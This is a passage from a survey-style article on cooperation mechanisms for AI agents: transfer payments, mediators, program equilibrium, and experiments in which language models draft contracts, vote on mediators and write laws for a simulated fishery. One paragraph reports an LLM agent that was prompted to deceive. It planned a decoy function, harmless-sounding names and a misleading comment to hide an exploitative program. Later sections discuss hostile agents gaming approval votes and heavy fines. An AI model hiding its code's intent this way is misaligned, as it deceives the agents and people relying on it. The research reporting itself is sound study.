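However, the procedure limits the damage because any player can stop after the first small promises. No equilibrium can therefore leave the players far from where they would have been without it. This assurance is more useful to an agent facing strangers than knowing that one of several equilibria is good.

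### Payments for keeping to a plan

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) restricts what an agent can pay for. A payment from agent i to agent j depends only on whether j sticks to an agreed strategy, and an escrow account could hold the money until j has complied. The plan must meet two conditions. An agent that deviates must forfeit at least as much in payments as it would gain. And no agent may pay more than the most it could lose if the agents it pays deviated, since otherwise it would be better off not paying.

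In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 0.6 each, a lone defector gets 1 and its victim 0, and two defectors get 0.2 each. If each agent promises the other 0.4 for cooperating and both cooperate, the payments cancel out and both still get 0.6. An agent that defected instead would gain 0.4 from the game but lose the other's 0.4 payment. Each agent is also willing to pay, because the other's defection could reduce its payoff by 0.6.

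Liu and colleagues prove that such payments can support any outcome with the largest total payoff in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate dealings with each of the others. But their result is for a weak kind of equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium of the game's agent normal form, which treats an agent's decision to pay and its later choice of action as if two separate players made them. A real agent can change both by withdrawing its payment and then defecting.

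They give a game in which that rules out cooperation. Two cooperators again get 0.6 each. The first player can get 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the second must pay it at least 0.4 to keep it cooperating. The first player will pay at most 0.2 in return. The second would then get at most 0.4, but it can get at least 0.5 by withdrawing its payment and defecting.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a mediator that offers each agent a package of a payment and a strategy. An agent must accept or decline the whole package, and it can no longer defect once it accepts. In any finite game, such packages can support the outcome with the largest total payoff as a Nash equilibrium of the game with the mediator. The scheme needs an enforcer that can control actions as well as money. It also relies on the other agents punishing any agent that declines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that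 this threat may not be credible, so the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

Liu and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on randomly generated polymatrix games. With payments, the algorithms reached higher total payoffs and had less to gain by deviating. But a fixed formula set each payment, so the simulations don't show that selfish agents would choose to pay these amounts.

### What a platform has to decide

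In the public-good game, a lone proposer can take the whole 4, alternating offers can split it 1 to 3, and small steps can split it evenly. If both agents make unlimited promises at once, no agreement to cooperate is stable. The builder of an agent marketplace therefore has to design the procedure for making offers as carefully as the list of permitted offers. The result can depend on who may commit first, whether others can refuse, how much an agent can promise in one step, and what happens when somebody walks away. Some experiments with language models use another procedure, putting proposals to a vote, which creates its own incentives.

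Jackson and Wilkie expect that where private promises fail, institutions will emerge to restrict which contracts are allowed, hold bonds or provide binding adjudication. A marketplace could build in any of these from the start. A deposit requirement, for example, would have stopped A from promising 20 units it didn't have.

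## Mediators and programs that act on the agents' behalf

A contract changes what an agent earns from its own actions, whereas a mediator can act for the agent. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study a third party that plays for any agents that choose to delegate to it. The mediator sees who has delegated and acts for them according to a plan that everyone knew in advance. It can't force anyone to take part, and Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) stress that agents can always play the game directly.

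The plan needs an instruction for every group that might delegate. With two traders there are three cases: both delegate, only A does, or only B does.

### One clause in the plan

Suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both traders if both delegate, and to defect for a trader that delegates alone. Each trader now has three options, and the payoffs (A's first) are:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
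|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates on its own, A gets 3 whether it defects or delegates. If B defects, A gets 1 either way. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. Delegating also gives A more than cooperating on its own would, whatever B does.

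Mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium even though delegating is weakly dominant, because if A is certain that B will defect, A does equally well by delegating or defecting. But even a small chance that B will delegate makes delegating the better choice for A.

If one clause is changed so that the mediator cooperates for a trader that delegates alone, delegating has the same effect as cooperating without a mediator. When both traders plan to delegate, A can withdraw and defect, earning 3 and leaving B with 0. B can anticipate this and does better to defect too. Neither trader delegates, and each again earns 1. Both plans have the same clause for when both traders delegate, so someone who checked only that clause would miss the fault.

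Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a result of Monderer and Tennenholtz. In a symmetric game, where all agents have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the largest total payoff in an equilibrium where everyone delegates to it. The mediator can do this by assigning roles at random, so that each agent expects an equal share. If one agent doesn't delegate, the mediator has the others play their part in a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. That agent then earns at most its payoff in that equilibrium, which can't exceed an equal share of the largest total.

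### Groups that leave together

A plan can deter any single agent from leaving and still fail when several leave at once. Suppose ten agents have 1 unit each, and a common fund doubles whatever they contribute and splits it equally among all ten. Each contributed unit gives every agent 0.2, so if all ten contribute, each receives 2, a net gain of 1.

A drafter who worries only about lone deserters might have the mediator contribute for everyone if all ten agents delegate, for nobody if exactly one is missing, and otherwise for the remaining delegators whenever that benefits them. A lone deserter gets 0 instead of 1, so no agent has a reason to leave alone. But if two agents leave together, the mediator contributes for the other eight, who still gain 0.6 each, and the deserters get 1.6 each. Neither deserter wants to return, because with nine delegators the mediator would contribute nothing.

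Under a stricter plan, the mediator contributes only when all ten agents delegate. If some leave, the best they can do is contribute among themselves, and even nine of them would gain only 0.8 each, so no group can leave and make all its members better off. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a strong mediated equilibrium and show that mediators can achieve this stability in a broad class of settings.

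The outcomes a mediator can support also depend on what it can observe. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators with different information and finds a natural class that supports fair and efficient outcomes, stable against deviations by groups of players. The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) can respond to the actions of players who don't delegate, as well as to their identities.

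The strict plan has an obvious drawback. One faulty agent that fails to delegate stops all ten contributions, and so does one saboteur.

### How much commitment can achieve

Two agents can also cooperate without a common mediator if each appoints its own representative. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the same reason that delegating was weakly dominant for the traders.

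Conditional commitments can easily become circular. Suppose two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. The flexible lawyer, for example, needs to know only which type of lawyer it faces.

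They proved that any finite two-player game has a single set of voluntary commitments with which each feasible pair of average payoffs can be reached in some equilibrium, provided each player gets at least its min-max payoff. A player's min-max payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For each trader that is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. "Voluntary" means that a player can still choose to play the original game without making or revealing any commitment.

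The traders could therefore agree to cooperate half the time and have A cheat B the other half. A would get 2.5 on average and B would get 1. They can choose between the two outcomes at random without a third party. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1, and their commitments add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the result is below 0.5, both cooperate, and otherwise only B does. Neither trader can bias the result, because it is uniformly random if the other's number is. If B asks for different odds, A's commitment defects.

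The theorem shows which outcomes are possible but does little to predict which one will occur. The same set of commitments also supports a 2.5 to 1 split in B's favour, an equal split at 2 each, and mutual defection. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players must coordinate closely to settle on one of these equilibria, and suggest that non-binding talk beforehand could help. Such talk can help the traders choose among commitments that change their incentives, though it couldn't change those incentives by itself.

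### Control in place of payment

Neither trader can spare a deposit, which was one problem with contracts. A mediator's plan involves no fines, so the traders don't need a deposit.

But the mediator does need control over the traders' actions, whereas the enforcer of a contract needs to control only the money at stake. The mediator must hold both A's file and access to B's machine, and release them together. If A keeps the file and only promises to send it, A can delegate and then cheat. Ivanov and colleagues rule this out by having the mediator carry out the actions itself, and mention cryptography as a possible substitute. The traders must also trust whoever runs the mediator, who could keep both the file and the machine time.

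The lack of payments also limits what a mediator can achieve when the agents' roles differ. Ivanov and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the traders' and add an option for the second player, B, to sacrifice itself, which gives A 5 and B nothing. This outcome has the largest combined payoff, but B would reject a mediator that always chose it, since B can get 1 by defecting. The mediator does best by choosing mutual cooperation and sacrifice equally often, which gives B 1 on average and a combined payoff of 4.5. With a contract, A could pay B slightly more than 1 for the sacrifice, and the combined payoff would be 5.

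### Mediators that learn their plan

In the theory, someone has to know the game well enough to write the mediator's plan. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained a mediator to find a plan by reinforcement learning, the method used in the early experiments with contracts. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and had one extra action, committing to the mediator. The mediator was a neural network that learned alongside the agents, and its reward was the sum of the committed agents' rewards.

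In the prisoner's dilemma, this simple version was enough to produce cooperation. Without a mediator, the agents almost always defected. With one, they committed to it about 96 percent of the time. The mediator cooperated in about 98 percent of cases when both agents had committed, and in about 1 percent when only one had. It learned to defect for an agent that committed alone, without being told to, because defecting earned that agent more.

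The simple mediator chose the best actions for the agents that committed to it, which made it profitable to stay out in a game with three agents and a common fund that doubled contributions. If two agents committed, the mediator contributed for both, because each then gained a third of a unit. The third agent gained 4/3 by staying out, more than the 1 it would have gained by joining.

The researchers added two conditions to the mediator's training. An agent that commits should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by committing. To apply these conditions, the mediator had to estimate what each agent would have earned had it made the other choice. During training, each condition's weight rose automatically while the mediator was violating it and fell once the mediator met it by some margin.

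In the three-agent game, the second condition requires the mediator to contribute only 75 percent of the time when two agents have committed. The outsider then expects three quarters of 4/3, which is 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. The trained mediator learned to contribute about 77 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, average rewards were 0.65 with the simple mediator and 0.89 with the constrained one. With ten agents, average rewards were almost zero with the simple mediator and 0.83 with the constrained one.

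Longer commitments also helped. In a version with three agents and ten turns, where contributions compounded, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 when agents could leave at every turn. When they had to commit for the whole game, it reached 0.99, and even the simple mediator reached 0.96. Commitment helps because each agent then needs to benefit only over the whole game, rather than at every turn.

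In the game with the sacrifice, the constrained mediator chose cooperation about 60 percent of the time and sacrifice about 40 percent. The total was about 4.35 out of a possible 4.5.

The researchers used small games so that they would know the best outcome in advance. They also set the mediator's goal, which was to benefit the agents that committed to it. Selfish agents drafting a mediator might choose a different goal, and the later experiments in which language models propose mediators are a better test of whether they would.

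### Programs that read each other's code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, removed the mediator's discretion by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses an action. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with formalizing it.

Suppose both traders submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither trader can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

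There is no circularity here, because the programs only compare text. Neither has to work out what the other will do.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. Each program compares every other player's program with its own. If one differs, the rest hold that player to its min-max payoff. This deters any player from deviating alone, but the proof doesn't cover groups that deviate together. In equilibrium, the programs can achieve any payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least its min-max payoff. Programs that share a lottery can sometimes do better. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which the best equal outcome for Tennenholtz's programs is 3⅛ each, while the commitments they propose can give each player 5.

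The players still need a trustworthy computer to ensure that the code A reads is the code B runs. Otherwise, B could display the cooperative program and run another. The computer has less power than a mediator because it makes no choices of its own, but two strangers on the internet cannot assume that such a computer is available.

### Why exact copies are fragile

The comparison fails if the two texts differ in any way. An extra space, a renamed variable or a different programming language makes both programs defect, even if both traders wanted to cooperate. Agents that write their programs separately would almost never produce the same text, so they would first have to agree on it word for word.

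*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that chooses its action based on its opponent's behaviour rather than the text of the opponent's program. With a small probability it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how that program acts against it, and copies that action. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

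The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 10 percent, the chain of simulations lasts ten steps on average before some program cooperates without running another simulation. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both traders cooperate.

A program that always defects gains little against the tolerant program. It gets 3 in the 10 percent of cases where the tolerant program cooperates unconditionally and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. Cooperating would have earned it 2. The tolerant program averages 0.9 against the defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

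Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, emphasise that simulation-based programs treat opponents that act alike in the same way, even if their code differs. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove a suitable statement about the opponent's code. Programs could also handle private information, such as whether A's file is any good. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds conditional commitments to reveal such information, and gives conditions under which agents can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

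### Language models write the programs

Until language models could write code, researchers mostly analysed programs they had written themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understood such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent when they had also replaced all other names with meaningless strings. It was evidently following the logic of the code and not just recognising familiar labels. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

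The researchers then asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In ten matches of 20 rounds each, pairs of separately written programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in the next round in 305 of 306 cases.

This is encouraging for agents that can't agree on a text in advance, but the test was easy. The same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, which suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat. Nobody tried to submit a program that resembled a cooperator and then defected. The matches were also repeated games, in which tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading any code. Tennenholtz's result is about a single encounter.

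A longer experiment with the model Kimi-K2 suggests that repetition accounted for much of the effect. Agents played ten matches of ten rounds and rewrote their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs analysed the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, as agents dropped the code analysis and settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents still adapted to each other, but did so between matches, when the model rewrote the program.

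Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals: to maximise their score, to maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or to maximise it using deception where useful. The other two types moderately exploited the cooperative agents. They also calculated which types would spread if those with above-average scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depends on the initial mix. In the Coin Game, where players can take coins on a grid at each other's expense, plain score-maximisers displaced both other types.

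One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to exploit the openness of the code against its opponent. Its program would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, the agent asked for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, harmless-sounding names, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program did predict the opponent's move, but it left out the decoy and the comment. The full version could have deceived an opponent that relied on names and comments, but one that ran the code, as Oesterheld's program does, would have seen how it played.

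## Language models that propose and vote on contracts and mediators

A contract or mediator can help the traders only if somebody drafts a good one and the others adopt it. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can do this. GPT-4 agents received a contract that left only one thing blank, the amount an agent would pay for defecting. A randomly chosen agent proposed the amount, and the group voted on it.

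The agents cooperated almost at once in the prisoner's dilemma, and they all contributed in full in 80 percent of runs of a public goods game. But in one run, an agent rejected contracts and free-rode, the others copied it, and contracting collapsed. In Harvest, the apple-picking game, agents played worse when they could also decide whom to contract with and for how long.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their agents wrote whole contracts and mediators, voted on them and played under the winner. The same models also played the same games with repeated play and with reputation, so the researchers could compare all four arrangements.

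### The games and the players

The test uses the same prisoner's dilemma that the two traders face. In the public goods game, three agents hold 1 unit each, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among them. A contributed unit returns only 0.5 to its owner, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. If all three do this, they keep 1 unit each, whereas they would get 1.5 each if they all contributed everything.

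In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both agents get that amount. If not, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 against an opponent that names 5 earns 6. Each agent wants to go just below the other, which leads both down to 2.

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest another 4 units in the second player's business, which quadruples all the money invested in it. The second decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, they get 10 each. But the second could keep all 20, so a first player that expects this doesn't invest, and they get 4 each.

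The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered directly. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers left the names of the games out of the prompts and labelled the actions with neutral codes, to discourage the models from reciting memorised answers. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Three repetitions provide little evidence about any single match-up, so the researchers rely mainly on averages.

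Without any mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in about 80 percent of public goods games.

### How agents draft and adopt a rule

A mediator draft is a short list that gives one action for each number of agents that might delegate. The mediator picks an action based only on how many agents have delegated, and it plays that action for all of them. For the prisoner's dilemma, the traders' plan would be a good draft.

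A contract draft assigns a whole number to each action. An agent that takes the action receives that amount from the others if the number is positive and pays it to them if the number is negative. Suppose the traders' contract assigns 0 to cooperating and −2 to defecting. The payoffs are then the same as under the earlier contract with a fine of 2, because the payments cancel if both defect.

The format, which attaches payments to actions and can't name a particular agent, is much narrower than the transfer rule of Christoffersen and colleagues. If both traders cooperate, any payments between them cancel, so A can't add the fee of 0.9 that gave it most of the gain. Payments also cancel under full cooperation in the other three games, so the proposer's advantage couldn't appear in this experiment.

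The agents then choose among the drafts by approval voting. Each agent marks every draft it finds acceptable, the draft with the most marks wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Two agents with equally good drafts can approve both. If each agent could instead use any draft, it would have to guess which one the others would pick.

A winning contract still needs every agent's signature. A winning mediator doesn't, because each agent decides for itself whether to delegate.

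### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can support better payoffs for everyone in subgame perfect equilibrium. Their theorem also covers repeated play and reputation if the chance of another round is high enough, though the simpler version of reputation supports only a Nash equilibrium.

The proof for contracts uses a payment, M, that each agent collects from every other agent if it plays its part in the better outcome. If M is larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating, playing its part is the dominant choice, and when every agent does so the payments cancel. In the traders' game, an M of 2 is enough. Each agent plans to propose this contract, approve no other, and sign it. If another draft wins or any agent refuses to sign, they all fall back on the original equilibrium.

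The proof for mediators is similar and uses a plan like the traders', with the original equilibrium in place of mutual defection.

None of this removes the bad equilibrium in which everyone refuses and defects. The theorem's guarantee is much the same for every mechanism, so it can't show which one real agents will use best.

### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

The researchers put all the games on one scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column below gives their averages across the six models. The scores for individual games come from applying the same scale to the payoffs in the paper.

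| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
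| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In repeated play, the same agents had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. An extended version of reputation also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners, and agents did worse with the extra information.

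Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests as a possible explanation that some mechanisms are easier for an agent to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator reduces the final decision to whether to delegate, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation record before using it. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but it is plausible, and agents mentioned uncertainty about other players far more often in their written reasoning under reputation.

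Nearly all of the contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. The two mechanisms are almost level in the prisoner's dilemma, contracts are slightly ahead in the traveler's dilemma, and mediators are slightly ahead in the trust game. The public goods game is the only one with three players, which probably hurts mediators more. If a mediator contributes only when all three agents delegate, one agent that doesn't delegate stops it from contributing for the other two. Under a signed contract with a large enough fine, each agent does better by contributing, no matter what the others do.

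The ranking is quite different in the stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each has a safer option if it doubts the other. Cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the hunters need only trust each other to choose it. Each agent scores 5 under full cooperation. Agents averaged 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and almost 5 with the simpler form of reputation. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

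### How good the drafts were

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether each draft, if the agents adopted it, would make cooperation a Nash equilibrium. A stronger test was whether it would make cooperation weakly dominant.

Most drafted mediators passed the weaker test. Delegating was an equilibrium with 80 to 89 percent of them in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often drafted bad mediators in both of these games, Qwen in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game. No mediator, however well drafted, could pass the stronger test in the traveler's dilemma or the trust game.

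The drafted contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 94 percent of the time in the public goods game and 81 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma comes from Qwen's drafts, which made cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. In this format, that happens only if the payments favour cooperating over defecting by exactly 1. Defecting gains 1 in the original game, so Qwen's contracts left agents indifferent between the two actions, and a fine one point higher would have made cooperation dominant.

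The trust game was the hardest to write a contract for. For most models, 50 to 67 percent of drafts succeeded, compared with 83 percent for Claude. In the traveler's dilemma, however, Claude's contracts tended to make cooperation no more than an equilibrium.

A few bad drafts do little harm if the agents can recognise a good one. At least one draft won every agent's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time in every setting except mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Agents signed winning contracts even more consistently, and the researchers conclude that one well-designed draft is often enough.

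Mediators more often failed at the next step, delegation. GPT-4o and Qwen didn't delegate reliably even when a mediator had won the vote. Their average scores with mediators were 0.243 and 0.583, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was dominant and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Why some models scored above full cooperation

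The contract scores differ widely from model to model.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.138 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.831 |
| Qwen | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.36 | 0.778 |
| Claude | 0.89 | 0.84 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.557 |
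| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.450 |

Full cooperation gives each agent exactly 1, and no other outcome has a larger total, so Gemini could average 1.138 only if other agents got less than 1.

Large fines make this easy. If the traders' contract sets a fine of 5 instead of 2, and A cooperates while B defects by mistake, A gets 5 and B ends up with −2. The drafting instructions set no upper limit on payments, and GPT-4o's random choices would have cost it money under any contract with a heavy fine.

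Gemini's surplus also depended on its opponents. Its score fell from 1.138 to 0.999 in a population that had adapted towards the more successful models. Tewolde and colleagues also ranked the models using a method that depends less on results against weak opponents. Under contracts, GPT-5.2 tied with this version of Gemini in that ranking.

Claude's low average comes entirely from the public goods game. Without it, Claude would average 0.85 and Qwen 0.52, which would reverse their order. Claude's average payoff in that game was 0.846 points, with an error margin of 0.624 across the three repetitions. A spread that large means Claude averaged less than 0.5 in at least one repetition. No player can get less than 0.5 in the original game, so Claude must have lost points through contract payments. The figures would fit two ordinary repetitions at about 1.47 points each and one at about −0.4.

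The average over all six models was 1.438 points and barely changed between repetitions. Contract payments cancel out in this average, so agents made about 88 percent of the possible contributions. The group cooperated well while Claude paid other agents a great deal.

Claude may have lost money by accepting terms that rewarded free-riding and then contributing anyway, or by breaking a sound contract and paying the fine. Poor drafting is an unlikely cause of the losses, since nearly all contract drafts for this game were sound and Claude was the best drafter in the trust game. The vote can't fully explain them either. A contract takes effect only after every agent has signed it, so Claude signed the contracts on which it lost money.

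Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This fits the first possibility better, but the averages can't confirm it. The format does allow such terms, since one sample ballot in the paper includes a contract that charges agents 6 for the action coded as cooperation and pays them 11 for defecting.

### What happens when successful models spread

Users may drop models that earn little and switch to ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that do well become more common. Each model starts with one sixth of the population. If xᵢ is model i's share and fᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, its next share is proportional to

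xᵢ · exp(0.1 fᵢ).

The shares are then scaled to add up to 1. If one model keeps earning 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5 percent per step. If the two started with equal shares, the first would be almost 150 times as common after 50 of the 1,000 steps the researchers ran.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the few cooperators and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, the average rose to 0.992 for repeated play, 1.000 for mediators and 0.999 for contracts. The researchers couldn't apply the method to reputation, where partners keep changing. Models that did well early didn't always last. With contracts in the public goods game, for example, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest as the mix of partners changed.

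Encouragingly, selfish selection favours cooperation once contracts or mediators are available, whereas the opposite happens without them. But the simulation only recalculates the averages as some of the six models become more common and others disappear, and no model learns. The rise to about 1 therefore shows that the remaining models cooperate almost perfectly with one another. A new model that had found a way to exploit them might spread just as quickly, but the simulation included no such model.

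### How far the robustness claim goes

Tewolde and colleagues conclude from the selection results that the mechanisms are robust to strong language models. This is reasonable if "strong" means good at pursuing points in these games. In GPT-5.2's classification of the agents' written reasoning, the agents justified their choices under the mechanisms mostly by their own payoff and by what others would rationally do, and almost never by concern for equal payoffs. This cooperation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models being kind.

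The claim doesn't extend to agents that want to cause harm. The models were prompted only to earn points, and none had special training or software for exploiting the others. The approval vote might offer little protection against a hostile agent. In a two-player game, a hostile agent can approve only its own draft. If its partner approves only the other draft, the hostile agent's draft still wins at least half the time. The partner can refuse to sign a bad contract, but that returns both to the original game. A hostile agent can also force that result by refusing to sign anything.

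The games favoured the mechanisms in other ways too. The agents knew every payoff, and the software detected every action and carried out each contract and mediator exactly as written. Trader A could not have hidden a corrupted file in this setting. Each contract expired after one play, so none had to last through changing conditions.

Tewolde later described the rankings as "not final verdicts", because the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. A different procedure for choosing contracts, or a reputation system with agreed standards for judging past behaviour, might change the rankings. Contracts do rank lower in the simulated marketplace where other researchers added attackers.

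Tewolde is now studying whether cooperation survives deceptive opponents without leaving weaker agents open to exploitation. The contract scores already give some reason for concern, since models took money from their partners without being told to target anyone. An agent built to exploit others could propose a fine of 100 for defecting, which looks strict but fair, and wait for a partner like GPT-4o to defect at random.

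## Laws written as programs and put to a vote

Rehm built a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. Its laws stay in force, unlike the one-off contracts in *CoopEval*, and can have consequences that nobody foresaw when voting.

The fishery comes from GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents can agree on catch limits, but nothing enforces them. Across this game and two similar ones, the best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all twelve months in 53 percent of runs. That fell to 33 percent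 when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined the group.

Other researchers had let language models make laws, but either nobody carried out the laws or the agents living under them had no vote. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents propose rules for invented legal cases, argue for them and vote, and an agent earns 10 points if its proposal wins. The simulation never applies the winning rule. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), 17 agents with invented life stories debate, legislate and hold elections under a constitution that the experimenters chose. Their laws also remain text. A stricter constitution and an AI mediator cut a score for power-seeking from 1.85 to 0.45, but the score comes from scanning the agents' language.

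In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language-model legislature writes and amends labour law for a company and three workers, and other models apply it by judging cases and setting penalties. Over six runs, the workers' welfare averaged 67.5 with these laws and 58.8 without any, although the company kept switching to practices that the law didn't yet cover. Neither the company nor the workers vote on the laws, whereas Rehm's agents vote on the laws that affect them.

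### A lake that can feed four

Write Sₜ for the stock of fish at the start of round t, and Cₜ for the most the lake can hold in that round. The stock changes as follows:

Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, Sₜ − total catch in round t))

The fish that the agents leave behind double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

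Rehm varies only the capacity:

| Setting | Capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the group can survive only if it saves enough of the early surplus to cover the later shortage. Under fatal scarcity, the shrunken lake can feed four agents indefinitely, but not five. If five agents take 7 units each from a lake of 56, they leave 21, which double to 42. The next round leaves 7, which double to 14, but the five agents need 35. To avoid this, the group must find resources outside the lake, remove a member or let one starve.

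### From program to law

In each round the agents fish, discuss possible rules, and may each propose one law. A law is a Python function that can read facts such as the current stock, the round number and each agent's past catches. It can change catch limits, the penalty for exceeding them, the agents' accounts, a shared treasury, the maximum size of the group, and who is still in the game, but not the number of fish.

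Before the vote, the software runs the law on a copy of the current state of the game. A validator rejects any law that does one of the following in this test run:

- creates or destroys money, since changes to the accounts and the treasury must add up to zero;
- sets a catch limit so low that an agent would starve even after using its savings;
- takes the treasury below zero;
- removes every agent.

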